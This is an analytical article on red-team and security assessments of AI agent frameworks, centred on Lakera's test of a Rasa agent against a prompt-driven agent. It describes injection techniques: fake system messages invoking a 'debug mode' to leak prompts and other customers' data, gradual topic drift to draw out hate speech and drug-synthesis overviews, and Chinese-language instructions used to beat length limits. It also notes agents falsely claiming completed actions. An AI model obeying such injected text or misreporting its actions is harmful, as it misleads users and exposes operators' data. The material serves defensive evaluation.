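# Independent security assessments of AI agent frameworks

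## What an agent framework is and how outsiders test one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, a web reader or a code interpreter. A conversational agent is one that users direct through chat or voice. Companies use these to answer customers' questions, look up accounts and take bookings. Developers usually build agents on an agent framework, which is reusable software that runs the model in a loop, handles tool calls, stores memory, routes requests and manages permissions. CrewAI, AutoGen, Rasa and Google's Dialogflow CX are all agent frameworks.

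Security firms, academic groups and government institutes attack these frameworks, and the agents developers build on them, and publish the weaknesses they find. Their reports can be hard to compare because an attack on "a CrewAI agent" may exploit the language model, CrewAI's own code, the program a developer wrote on top of it or the server running that program, and each needs a different fix.

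### One request, step by step

*Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Milliman, describes a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall that the firm built as a target for testers. A customer might ask it, for example, which hotels in Newquay have a room available.

The framework receives the message and adds it to the conversation so far. The developer has added a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on the agent's purpose and what it must refuse, and often a guardrail, a filter or classifier that checks the model's input or output. Milliman's guardrail lets through questions about travel in Cornwall. The attacker at this stage is a customer with bad intentions who can type anything. Because the agent keeps track of the conversation, the attacker can see how it responds and rephrase the request.

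Next, the framework combines the system prompt, the conversation and a description of each tool into one text and sends it to the model. The developer chooses how much the model can decide on its own. In a prompt-driven agent, the rules are in the model's instructions and the model decides each step freely. In a process-guided agent, the model selects among predefined business processes and program code controls each step. *Why AI Agent Architecture Matters More Than You Think* (Goerz, 2025) puts Rasa's agents in this class. Attackers can also exploit the tool descriptions. Agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together.

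The model outputs a request to search the hotel database. The framework turns that output into a call to a function that the developer has written and given credentials. An attacker who cannot reach the database directly can still influence the call by influencing the model's output. DeepKeep, the Israeli security company that tested Milliman's assistant, prompted it to insert false records and add a column to the hotels table. The agencies also warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up and not at every call, an attacker can use an approval that should have expired.

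When the database returns a result, the framework adds it to the model's next input. Anyone who can write to the source can therefore put text in that input. Here that includes every hotel owner with a listing, and in other systems it may include the author of a web page or the sender of an email. None of these people needs an account with the agent.

The framework then delivers the reply, and the developer decides how to display it. A chat window that renders links and images will also render those supplied by an attacker. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk by members of NVIDIA's red team, showed how a planted email could make an office assistant answer a payroll question by asking for the user's email address and password. The assistant then gave the user a link that looked like the company's payroll site but led to the attacker's site, with the user's credentials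 included in the URL.

Finally, the framework may store the exchange, or a summary of it, for later sessions. The developer sets what to keep and for whom. If an attacker plants text in this memory, the framework can supply it to later sessions as trusted background. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes such an attack on Google's Gemini, in which corrupted memories influenced answers weeks later.

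How thoroughly anyone can test an agent depends on the paths data can take through it. Lynch and Harang grade agents by autonomy. In a simple chain of calls, the tester knows in advance how all the data will flow. If the chain branches, the tester can still trace the data. Once the model can loop back and try again, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, and no test will cover them all.

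### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A direct prompt injection is a user's message written to override the developer's instructions to the model. When a user asked Milliman's assistant for a beef stew recipe, it replied that it could help only with travel. The user then asked for a small program that connected a hotel booking to a calendar and included a function that returned the recipe. The assistant wrote the program, including the recipe's ingredients and quantities. The guardrail allowed this because it checked the message's topic, which was a hotel booking.

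An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In Milliman's second example, the owner of the cheapest and worst-rated hotel in Newquay adds a fake official notice to the hotel's database record, stating that the other hotels have lost their licences and that guests must come to this one. When a customer later asks about rooms, the agent replies that only one hotel is available. The customer's question is innocent, so filtering it would not catch the attack. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking.

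Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and the database runs them. The fix is a parameterised query, which defines the command in advance so that nothing entered as a value can run as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the customer's question and the hotel's record are all part of that sequence. Developers can mark some passages as data, train the model to prefer instructions from certain positions, or run a detector over the input. These measures make a successful injection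 less likely, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish instructions from data, and David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

If that is right, testers who try hard enough will usually manage to inject a prompt, so the informative finding is what the injected agent could then reach. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted go-between that a stranger can always talk into misusing its authority, and designing the system on the assumption that this will happen.

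### Where the fault lies

Some faults are in the model itself, such as its failure to separate instructions from data and its tendency to give in to pressure over a long conversation. Only the company that trains the model can work on these directly, and every agent that uses the model inherits them, whatever the framework.

A flaw in a framework's shared code affects every developer who built on it, and one corrected version can fix it for all who install it. PandasAI, a library for questioning tables of data in plain language, had a model write Python to answer the user's question and then ran that code on the host machine. Lynch and Harang showed that a crafted question could make it run an attacker's program, a flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-12366. The defect was the lack of any barrier between the model's output and the machine, so a more cautious model would have made the attack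 harder without fixing the defect. The usual barrier is a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate the code an agent runs from the host and the network.

Milliman's assistant could alter the structure of its own hotel table because the developer gave a tool more authority than booking a room requires. This is a fault in the application, so no new version of a framework would have fixed it. The six agencies describe a similar case, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

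Deployment faults arise when the operator runs the software carelessly, for instance by sharing one secret key among several agents, letting a list of permitted commands go out of date or failing to separate the agents' environments. Milliman describes an example from February 2026, when an attacking AI agent got into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and took 46.5 million chat messages. The agent entered through a SQL injection flaw, a long-known type of application fault, behind 22 endpoints that required no login.

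Incidents often involve more than one of these layers. In the Newquay case, the model treated a hotel's advertisement as an official notice, the framework had placed the record in the same text as the instructions, and the developer had let owners enter any text in a field the agent would read. Lynch and Harang say that most "AI" vulnerabilities do damage only when combined with a conventional one. So when a report calls a framework vulnerable, it helps to check whether the same attack would have worked on a different framework with the same model and tools.

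### Four ways of assessing

A red-team assessment is a time-limited exercise in which testers attack a running system as an adversary would and report what worked. It is good at finding faults that appear only in combination, such as two harmless tools that together leak a customer's data. Testers often report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal under the test's own rule for success, and the refusal rate is the share that the agent declines. The two need not add up to 100%, since an attack can also fail because the agent misunderstands it or a tool rejects the call. A red team cannot show that a system is free of faults, and from outside it often cannot tell which layer failed.

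In a source-code audit, assessors read the program's code. This method works best for finding faults in the framework itself. Someone reading PandasAI's code could trace the path from model output to execution without sending a message, and could find a missing permission check on a route that no tester's conversation happened to take. The code doesn't show how a particular model will respond to a particular attempt at persuasion, or how an operator has configured the server.

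A scripted benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks and scores the results automatically. Because the attacks don't change, it can compare two models, or the same agent before and after an update, more fairly than a human team, whose results vary with mood and luck. But real attackers adapt. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that predefined targets and attacks that never adjust give a false sense of security. He contrasts such tests with Gray Swan Arena, a public contest in which participants attacked 50 agents and produced 60,000 policy violations. He reports a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. These figures are consistent only if the first counts targets that were breached at least once and the second counts individual conversations. A benchmark that tried each attack once would produce a result closer to the second figure, which would make the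 agent look fairly safe.

The fourth method, which involves no attack, is to collect and compare security advisories. An advisory is a published notice of one vulnerability in a product, usually with a severity and a fixed version. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, did this in a survey of 53 agent projects. The workflow platform n8n had the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. This method catches flaws in the outside packages that a framework uses, which a test of one agent would probably miss. In March 2026, for example, someone placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that CrewAI and dozens of other frameworks use to reach their language models. The backdoored version was available for three hours and was downloaded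 nearly 47,000 times.

However, advisory counts are a poor way to rank frameworks by safety. They include only vulnerabilities that were found, reported and published, so a project with many users and an open reporting policy will look worse than a neglected one. They also don't cover the private applications that companies build on a framework, since companies seldom publish advisories for those.

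### How an engagement runs

A commissioned test begins with a threat model, which states the assumptions about who attacks, with what access and for what purpose. *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (Deutsch, 2026) describes the practice at Parloa, whose platform runs customer-service agents. Parloa's testers act as hostile callers and attack through conversation, in one turn or many. They do not test the network, the servers or the software supply chain. That scope is reasonable, but a good result is no evidence that the excluded parts are secure.

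The parties then agree on how much access the testers get. DeepKeep tested Milliman's assistant through its public endpoint without seeing the code, as an outside attacker would. Other testers receive the system prompt, logs or source code, which makes it easier to trace the causes of what they find. According to *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen agrees beforehand on test accounts, data boundaries, forbidden actions and the conditions for stopping. Its testers then map the agent's tools and permissions, and often find that the agent can do more than its makers intended.

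Testing usually combines automated runs with human testers. A typical Parloa engagement uses 30 to 40 scenarios, each a briefing for a simulated attacker with details that vary from run to run, and generates 1,000 to 1,500 or more conversations. Human testers then probe the weaknesses the automated runs found, and their discoveries become new scenarios in the catalogue. ZwillGen's testers sometimes work without a prescribed attack. They give the agent an objective, block the obvious route and watch whether it asks for help, stops or looks for a way around the obstacle.

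A suspicious reply needs to be verified before it counts as a finding, because agents make things up, and one that claims to have changed a booking may have changed nothing. In one of DeepKeep's tests, the assistant accepted a false system instruction and a story of hardship, then confirmed that it had added a free night. Milliman classes this as financial loss, but whether any money was lost depends on whether the booking system recorded the night, which the agent's reply doesn't show. Deutsch's team therefore checks the record of tool calls, using fixed rules where possible, for example that no account lookup came before the identity check. For questions of meaning, such as whether the agent endorsed a false claim, the team uses a second language model as judge, and human analysts review that model's mistakes.

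Testers give each confirmed finding a severity rating, commonly on a scale from None or Low to High or Critical. The report should include enough evidence for someone else to repeat the attack. ZwillGen, for example, keeps prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs and configuration changes. It also separates conventional vulnerabilities from unsafe model behaviour, orchestration faults and product design choices, because different people have to act on each.

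Sources disagree about how to fix injection failures. Deutsch writes that stronger wording in the system prompt can fix many of them. ZwillGen's testers repeatedly found that an agent could reinterpret or bypass such wording, and David C would rely mainly on ordinary program code that limits what the agent can do. To retest a repaired agent, Parloa runs the same attacks again and reports what changed. Passing this retest is strong evidence that a missing permission check has been fixed, but weaker evidence that a reworded prompt works, because an attacker can rephrase without limit and the old attacks may now fail only in their original wording.

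### The OWASP labels

Most reports tag their findings with codes from two lists that OWASP maintains. The Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component inside an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with codes ASI01 to ASI10, takes over once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and set events in motion. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the agentic list in December 2025. These are the entries that matter for the assessments in the following sections, with the LLM codes in their 2025 numbering:

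| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Crafted input changes what the model does |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Output reveals private or confidential data |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | The system has more power to act than its task needs |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | The developer's instructions, and any secrets in them, get out |
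| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests exhaust resources or run up costs |
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Borrowed or inherited credentials give access nobody granted |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin or agent is compromised |
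| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False content in stored context distorts later answers |

OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its LLM list in August 2026 and changed the order. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third and improper output handling last, while system prompt leakage has become the broader "hidden context exposure". LLM05 in an older report therefore refers to a different risk from the fifth entry in the new edition.

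The ranking mostly reflects practitioners' opinions. Their votes carried 75% of the weight, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection ranked first despite having few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to block it. Another possibility is that databases designed for software defects record it badly.

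The labels also don't sort findings very strictly. When DeepKeep's testers nudged the travel assistant into inventing a horror story about locals and tourists, Milliman filed the result under ASI10, the entry for rogue agents. Another assessor might have called it misinformation, which has its own entry on the LLM list.

### What "independent" can mean

Outside testers can depend on the company they assess in several ways. The company may pay them, choose the scope, design the test, build the target or decide what to publish. Rasa's web page *AI Agent Security Starts With Architecture* offers a report by the security firm Lakera and presents the work as an independent red-team assessment. Lakera carried out the attacks, but Rasa designed the evaluation and wrote both of the agents under attack, one of them with its own product. Rasa also published the code of both agents, so others can rebuild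 them and repeat the tests. Parloa, which does not claim to be independent, tests agents that run on its own platform on behalf of the customers who operate them.

A tester can also have a commercial interest in finding problems. After DeepKeep broke Milliman's assistant, Milliman tried DeepKeep's firewall on it and reported that the firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. Both numbers may be accurate, but DeepKeep stood to gain if the original guardrail looked weak and the replacement looked strong.

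These ties affect some results more than others. A successful attack, documented with its transcript and tool calls, can convince a reader regardless of who paid for the test. The ties cast much more doubt on a claim that an agent resisted attack, because that claim depends on how hard the testers tried, how long they had and whether the target was representative, all of which the assessed company may have influenced. They cast even more doubt on comparisons between two products, because whoever sets up both for testing can unintentionally make one weaker.

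Researchers who choose their own target, fund their own work and publish without asking permission avoid most of these problems. But they usually get less access, and many of them work for firms that sell security products. In public contests, many people with no tie to the developer attack the system, although developers may still help run the contest. For example, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its study of one such contest with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier AI laboratories.

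## Lakera's test of a Rasa agent and a prompt-driven agent

In September 2025 Lakera attacked two mock car-buying assistants that Rasa had built, a process-guided agent on Rasa's own framework and a prompt-driven agent. Lakera's report, *Rasa Agent Analysis*, gives the prompt-driven agent a High severity rating in all seven categories of attack and gives the Rasa agent no High ratings. Rasa presents this as evidence that an agent's architecture determines how well it withstands attack. Lakera's findings support that conclusion well in some categories and poorly in others.

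Both assistants could recommend vehicles, work out financing, check whether a customer qualified for a loan, and search dealers' stock and the web. Neither had a guardrail, although Lakera recommends guardrails for agents in production. Rasa designed the comparison to present both approaches in a strong and realistic form. It left on the Rasa agent's response rephraser, an optional component that makes replies sound more natural but makes the agent easier to attack. It gave the prompt-driven agent a tightly scoped system prompt with explicit instructions not to reveal its configuration.

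Lakera's testers acted as hostile customers, sending crafted messages and watching the replies. They seem to have known how the Rasa agent worked internally, since the report shows the structure of the rephraser's prompt and gives exact character limits for its input. That would make them better informed than the attackers an ordinary deployment faces. The testers concentrated on what Lakera calls direct manipulation, and none of the evidence they describe involves instructions planted on a web page for the agents to find.

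### How each agent handles a message

The prompt-driven agent is a thin wrapper around a language model. The model receives each customer message directly, along with the system prompt and descriptions of its tools. Goerz lists four tools: a dealer search, a finance calculator, web research and a loan check. The model infers what the customer wants, calls tools and writes the reply. No program code tracks the customer's progress through a purchase.

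In the Rasa agent, by contrast, the developer first writes flows, which are predefined sequences of steps for one business task, such as arranging a loan. Each flow has slots, named fields for the facts it needs, such as the price of the car. When a message arrives, the model translates it into commands. Rasa's documentation page *LLM Command Generators* gives the example of a bank customer who answers "yes" to a question and asks for their balance in the same message. The model should output two commands, one to fill the slot with the answer and one to start the balance flow.

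The model chooses its commands based on a prompt that, according to Rasa, contains the conversation history, the active flow, the slot awaiting a value and other flows that may be relevant. It can start or cancel a flow, fill a slot, ask which flow the customer meant, repeat the last message or look up an answer. Code then carries out the flow's steps, calls any functions they need and takes the reply from a template the developer wrote.

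This model also reads the customer's text, so an attacker can mislead it. But none of its commands prints the system prompt or writes a speech. A misled model can start the wrong flow or put a false value in a slot, and the damage then depends on what the flow can do and what it checks first. NVIDIA similarly advises developers to read the model's output for its intent, then map that intent to a predefined set of permitted functions.

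After the code has picked a template, the rephraser makes a further call to a model, which rewords the template before it goes to the customer. According to Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser*, the prompt for this call can contain the template reply, the customer's latest message, and either a summary of the conversation or a transcript of recent turns, five by default. Rasa warns on the same page that a malicious user could override the developer's instructions through their messages. Developers can turn the rephraser on for all replies, for selected ones or for none. By default, it rewords the framework's stock replies and any others that the developer has marked.

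In the agent that Lakera tested, the history given to the rephraser included at most 90 characters of each exchange. This makes it harder for an attacker to build up a false story over many turns, because most of each turn is dropped before the next. Lakera credits this limit with much of the rephraser's resistance. Rasa's description of the summary and transcript modes mentions no such limit, so it may have been specific to this agent or version. A Rasa agent that keeps more history might be easier to manipulate.

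### The ratings

Lakera gave each agent one rating per category:

| What the attack aimed at | Prompt-driven agent | Rasa agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding the developer's instructions | High | Medium |
| Help with crime or other dangerous acts | High | Low |
| Copyrighted text | High | Low |
| Misuse of the application or its tools | High | Low |
| Leaks of confidential information | High | None |
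| Offensive or harmful content | High | None |
| Disruption of the service | High | None |

The report does not define the four grades or give the number of attempts behind each one, so it is useful mainly for its descriptions of the attacks.

### How the testers broke the prompt-driven agent

Software usually sends a chat model the conversation as a series of messages, each labeled by source, such as "system" for the developer's instructions and "user" for what the customer typed. The testers sent customer input that imitated these labels, and the model treated it as if it came from the developer. In one attack, they wrote a fake system message declaring a "debug mode" in which the agent had to add internal information to its answers. The agent then output its full system prompt and the descriptions of its tools, despite instructions to withhold them. An attacker can use such a leak to plan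 the next attack, since it reveals the agent's tools and rules.

Blunt requests often failed because Rasa had written a strong system prompt. The testers therefore moved the conversation away from car buying gradually, making each request look like a modest extension of the last. To get hate speech, they had the assistant act as a history researcher, started with academic questions about racist groups, and ended by asking for speeches in the style of racist propaganda. They moved from cars to chemistry in a similar way and got a high-level account of how to make methamphetamine.

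The testers asked about break-ins as a buyer might when judging a vehicle's security, and the agent explained step by step how thieves hot-wire older models. A guardrail that checked only the topic, like the one on Milliman's travel assistant, would probably have allowed this because the conversation stayed on the subject of cars.

Some attacks combined the two techniques. The testers asked for dealership transcripts in which staff or customers might swear, then injected a rule telling the agent to output only the swear words. They also used overrides and drift to obtain complete song lyrics and long book excerpts.

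In the self-harm case, the testers began with emotional messages about buying a car and slowly moved towards passive self-harm, using metaphor and indirect language. The agent echoed their language back. Lakera notes that this could happen without any override of the system prompt, so a customer in real distress might get a similar reply without trying to attack the agent.

Lakera used the false debug mode again to make the agent display the raw input and output of its tools. These included another customer's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. To test availability, the testers sent a heavy, multi-step request, which made the application unresponsive for all users for 45 seconds. Another crafted input caused repeated error messages and made the rest of that conversation unusable.

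Lakera tagged all seven findings with LLM01, OWASP's code for prompt injection, so the seven High ratings are better read as consequences of one weakness. Once the testers could override the system prompt, they could extract the agent's configuration, make it write propaganda or have it recite lyrics. If Lakera had split content safety into separate categories for profanity, hate speech and self-harm, the agent would probably have received nine High ratings without being any less secure.

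### What the testers got from the Rasa agent

Most of the successful attacks on the Rasa agent exploited the rephraser. The testers put style instructions in their messages, and the rephraser applied them to the templates. The agent inserted emojis, added fun facts, attached a "#Log" tag to ordinary replies and switched to Spanish. It also introduced itself as "AceCryptoBot" from "GBank". Some of these changes persisted because part of the instruction stayed in the conversation history and re-entered the prompt on the next turn. Lakera rated this Medium and called the observed effects minor, since the agent mostly stayed on the subject of cars.

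The 90-character limit made longer instructions difficult, so the testers wrote one in Chinese, which fits more meaning into each character. This got the Rasa agent to insert a single line from a Taylor Swift song into its advice about cars. The result received a Low rating for intellectual property. In the same category, the prompt-driven agent had reproduced complete lyrics.

When the testers asked how thieves steal cars, the Rasa agent gave only general answers. In the exchanges that Goerz reproduces, it discussed the lack of immobilisers in many Hyundai and Kia models, the dealers' free fix and a legal settlement worth more than $200 million, but it did not explain how to steal the cars. The agent presented these answers as research results, so they evidently relied on its web search. Lakera considered the web search the most likely way to bring in unrelated topics and found that Rasa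 had scoped it tightly. The agent's resistance here may therefore come partly from how Rasa configured the search, as well as from the flows.

The testers also packed triggers for many flows into a single message, within a 420-character limit, and the agent responded to all of them in one turn. An attacker could use this to run up the operator's bill, an attack called "denial of wallet". Each such message would count only once toward a limit on messages per minute, even though it triggers many costly operations.

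Lakera describes this attack as trying to overload the rephraser, but the rephraser only rewords replies. The command step starts the flows. In Rasa's current documentation, the standard prompts for several models include an instruction to start all relevant flows at once when a message clearly matches more than one. If the tested agent had a similar instruction, it was working as intended. Turning off the rephraser would then do little to stop the attack, but limiting the number of flows per message would stop it.

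Lakera reports that the Rasa agent showed no vulnerabilities in the other three categories. Goerz writes that the agent answered the debug-mode message by offering to help find a car and asking what type the customer wanted.

### How well the agents did their job

Lakera also compared how well the assistants served ordinary customers. The Rasa agent moved people quickly from choosing a car to paying for it. In one pair of conversations, it brought up financing on its own, while the prompt-driven agent discussed it only after the customer did. The Rasa agent also behaved much the same across sessions. The prompt-driven agent needed more turns and was less consistent, sometimes giving very relevant advice and sometimes missing the point.

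The Rasa agent did worse than the prompt-driven agent when a customer's needs did not match a predefined flow. When a family had complicated requirements, the Rasa agent kept to its set process, while the prompt-driven agent adapted its advice. The Rasa agent redirected an out-of-scope question about financing that the prompt-driven agent answered in detail. The Rasa agent also sometimes got stuck repeating its financing prompts, while the prompt-driven agent asked for clarification and then answered directly. Lakera found that the rigid flows could force customers to rephrase their questions or give up on them.

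The loops and the security results have a common cause, since an agent that stays in its flow when a customer asks an unusual question also stays in it when an attacker tries to divert it. This makes the security ratings hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness. An agent that answered every message with the same greeting would probably be rated None in most categories. Lakera supports its performance findings with paired screenshots but gives no rates for completed purchases, abandoned conversations or loops, so a company choosing between the two designs could not tell from the report how many honest customers it would frustrate for each attack it prevented.

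### Did the architecture make the difference?

Architecture best explains the difference in results when the harm lies in what the agent writes. The prompt-driven agent's model wrote every reply, so an attacker who controlled the model controlled the text. Most of the Rasa agent's text came from templates. This explains well why the testers got propaganda, lyrics and a full system prompt from the prompt-driven agent, but emojis and a single lyric from the Rasa agent. The rephraser was the Rasa agent's weakest point because it was one of the few places where a model could still write to the customer.

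The explanation accounts less well for the stall. Lakera attributes the stall to how this application handled concurrent requests, not to an inherent weakness of prompt-driven agents. A developer could prevent one customer's request from blocking the others without changing how the model makes decisions. A badly written server could also stall a process-guided agent.

Lakera is less definite about the exposure of the customer's financial data, which it says may reflect weaknesses in this implementation. It raises the objection that no production system would let an agent read every customer's records, but argues that needing to add such protection is itself a limitation of the architecture. A more flexible agent needs more safeguards, it says, and these make the agent less efficient and adaptable.

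That reply is insufficient because the check on whose records a request may read normally belongs in the tool's code. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* requires this check in any application that connects a model to a database. A Rasa flow that called a function without this check could also retrieve the wrong customer's record. The flow's template would offer some protection by displaying only the fields the developer had chosen, while the prompt-driven agent could print everything the tool returned. But the developer would have to write the access check in either case, and doing so need not make the conversation less flexible.

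The data exposure and the stall also harmed other customers most directly. In the other attacks, the offensive or dangerous text appeared in the tester's own session, though such text can still do damage, for example if someone posts a screenshot or follows the instructions. If better engineering would have prevented the data exposure and the stall, the architectural advantage that Lakera demonstrated is mainly in controlling what the agent says to its attacker.

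If the two agents used different models, or different versions of the same model, that could also explain part of the gap. Lakera's report does not name either agent's model and refers readers to the public code for the full implementations. Rasa's current documentation does not show which model its agent used, because the rephraser's default is now a version of GPT-5.1 dated November 2025, two months after the test.

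Lakera also publishes a risk index that compares models under attack, and its results suggest that the choice of model matters. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) ranked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifth in a May 2025 test, with an overall risk score of 71.62 and category scores from 50.0 to 83.1. The Rasa assessment has no comparable scores, but it does distinguish between failures of the underlying model's safety training, which produce output harmful in any setting, and failures to keep an application within its role. The methamphetamine answer involved both. A model that refused to discuss the synthesis could have lowered that rating without any change to the architecture.

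The Rasa agent's three None ratings are also hard to interpret without a count of attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a public contest, about one in 30 of the 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 agents succeeded. At that rate, if each try is independent, ten tries will all fail about 71% of the time, but a hundred will all fail only about 3% of the time. A None rating based on ten attempts would therefore be much weaker evidence than one based on a hundred.

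The contest also gives independent evidence that agents in which a model acts autonomously break their policies under attack, so the prompt-driven agent's failures are believable even though Rasa built it. Measuring how much better a process-guided agent would do would require running the same attacks on both designs.

The testers focused on direct manipulation, so Lakera's results also don't establish how either agent would handle text planted on a web page. Both agents searched the web, and an attacker could have tried to influence them through a page they might read. In the prompt-driven agent, text from such a page would reach the model that chose tools and wrote replies. The Rasa agent's flows should limit what planted text could make it do, but its research answers might still include a false claim about a car or a dealer.

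Rasa has reasonable replies to some of these doubts. It left the rephraser on, which made its own agent easier to attack and accounted for most of the weaknesses Lakera found. It also hardened the competing agent's system prompt enough that the testers often needed many turns to get past it. The testers adapted their attacks to the Rasa agent, as the Chinese instruction and the crowded message show, rather than just reusing those written for the other agent. Sceptics can also use the published code to swap the models, add access checks and repeat the attacks.

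Lakera tested only one build of each design, so its results cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the skill of the builders. Rasa's engineers have far more reason to be good at building flows than prompt-driven agents. The prompt-driven agent let one request block every user and could read any customer's finances, so a better one could have been built. A more convincing comparison would use the same model and tools for both designs, have several teams build each one, and subject every build to the same number of attacks, with the rephraser on in some runs and off in others. Lakera cautions that the deficiencies may partly reflect incomplete implementations rather than the limits of either approach.

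### How Rasa retells the result

In the version of her post marked as updated on 23 November 2026, Goerz drops that caution and writes that the difference "came from architecture, not prompting". She states that both agents were mock-ups, that the results apply to the versions tested in September 2025, and that companies should still red-team a process-based agent. But she reports the 45-second stall and the leaked customer data without Lakera's remarks about the implementation.

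In her table of results, she also renames Lakera's "Application and Agent Abuse" category "Data Exposure" and puts "no cross-user leakage" beside the Rasa agent's Low rating. Lakera gave that rating because one message could trigger many flows, a finding her post leaves out. Readers would conclude that the Rasa agent had been tested for data exposure and had passed with a small deduction, and they would not learn that a customer might be able to run up the operator's costs.

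According to the post, the process-based Rasa agent "held up" against three OWASP risks: prompt injection, improper output handling and system prompt leakage. This is accurate for system prompt leakage, since Lakera's testers could not extract the prompt. It overstates the result for the other two risks, because Lakera tagged three of the Rasa agent's findings as prompt injection and two as improper output handling. Those findings were, however, less severe than the prompt-driven agent's.

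Goerz defines a High severity finding as one that compromises confidentiality, integrity or safety, a definition that does not appear in Lakera's report. An agent that introduces itself as another company's bot might count as a loss of integrity, and therefore as High, but Lakera rated it Medium. She also writes that minor changes to the rephrasing prompt would resolve the Medium finding, which conflicts with her post's main argument that an attacker can override rules written into a prompt. Lakera proposes the firmer remedy of switching the rephraser off. It reports no retest with either change.

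Rasa's other publications depart further from Lakera's findings. Goerz (2025), in *Rasa Agent Significantly Outperforms Prompt-Based LLM in Security Test*, says the report concluded that the Rasa agent performed reliably "without sacrificing flexibility", but Lakera concluded that the agent's predictability made it less flexible. The same post claims that the Rasa agent gave a better user experience, without mentioning the loops or that conversations with the prompt-driven agent were more natural. It also says the Rasa agent helped a user "with ease" with a complicated query of the kind that stalled the prompt-driven agent, whereas Lakera's illustration shows the Rasa agent rejecting denial-of-service attacks.

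Rasa advertises "7x fewer security failures" on the report's download page. Lakera did not publish a count of failures, but counting the categories rated Medium or High gives that ratio, with seven for the prompt-driven agent and one for the Rasa agent. Including the Low ratings makes it seven to four. Rasa also describes its agent on the page as resistant to jailbreak attempts, the category in which the agent received its worst rating.

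In *The Moltbot / Clawdbot Moment*, an article for Rasa about personal AI assistants, Rivera (2026) attributes the prompt-driven agent's drift to the technology itself rather than to a failure of implementation. His argument is reasonable for this weakness, since a model that processes instructions and conversation together can fail to give the instructions priority. But he also says that all of the Rasa agent's vulnerabilities came from the rephraser, whereas Lakera says that most did. Unlike Goerz's announcement, his article acknowledges that the prompt-driven agent handled nuanced requests better and felt more natural in open-ended conversation.

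Rasa has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the framework that performed better. *Enterprise-Grade Security*, Rasa's white paper for corporate customers, presents the separation of language from action as a reason to buy the framework and claims that even adversarial inputs cannot "trigger unintended behavior". The changed identity and the inserted lyric in Lakera's test are counterexamples, although neither gave the testers control over a tool.

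Lakera's interests are less straightforward. The company sells Lakera Guard, which monitors the inputs and outputs of AI applications and blocks attacks. Neither agent in the test had guardrails, and one failed in every category, which helps advertise such a product. But Goerz's claim that guardrails only "patch symptoms" while good design blocks the attack entirely would hurt Lakera's sales, and Lakera's report does not make that claim. Lakera twice recommends adding guardrails in production, and Rasa's white paper names Lakera Guard as a tool that Rasa's customers could integrate.

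The two companies had also worked together before the test. Goerz (2023), in *LLM Security in the Enterprise*, describes a joint webinar with Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, and Rasa's co-founder Alan Nichol, whom the 2025 report names as Rasa's contact. In November 2025, two months after the test, Rasa's *Mind the Security Gap* (2025) advertised a joint online event about the results with Rivera and Matt Fiedler, one of the Lakera contacts in the report. These ties matter most for the three None ratings, because readers have to trust that Lakera tried hard to break its partner's product.

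## The same application attacked on CrewAI and AutoGen

A few months before Lakera tested Rasa's two assistants, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more controlled comparison. The group built the same investment assistant on CrewAI and on AutoGen, with the same instructions, language models and tools, and ran nine attacks on both versions. *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* (2025) concludes that most of the weaknesses do not depend on the framework.

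Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, extended this work to a larger application and five models. They report refusal rates of 52.3% on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI, and suggest that AutoGen gives developers stronger baseline security. Their individual results fit Unit 42's view better than the two percentages suggest, even though their conclusion seems to be the opposite.

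CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen are open-source frameworks that let a developer divide work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

### Unit 42's investment assistant

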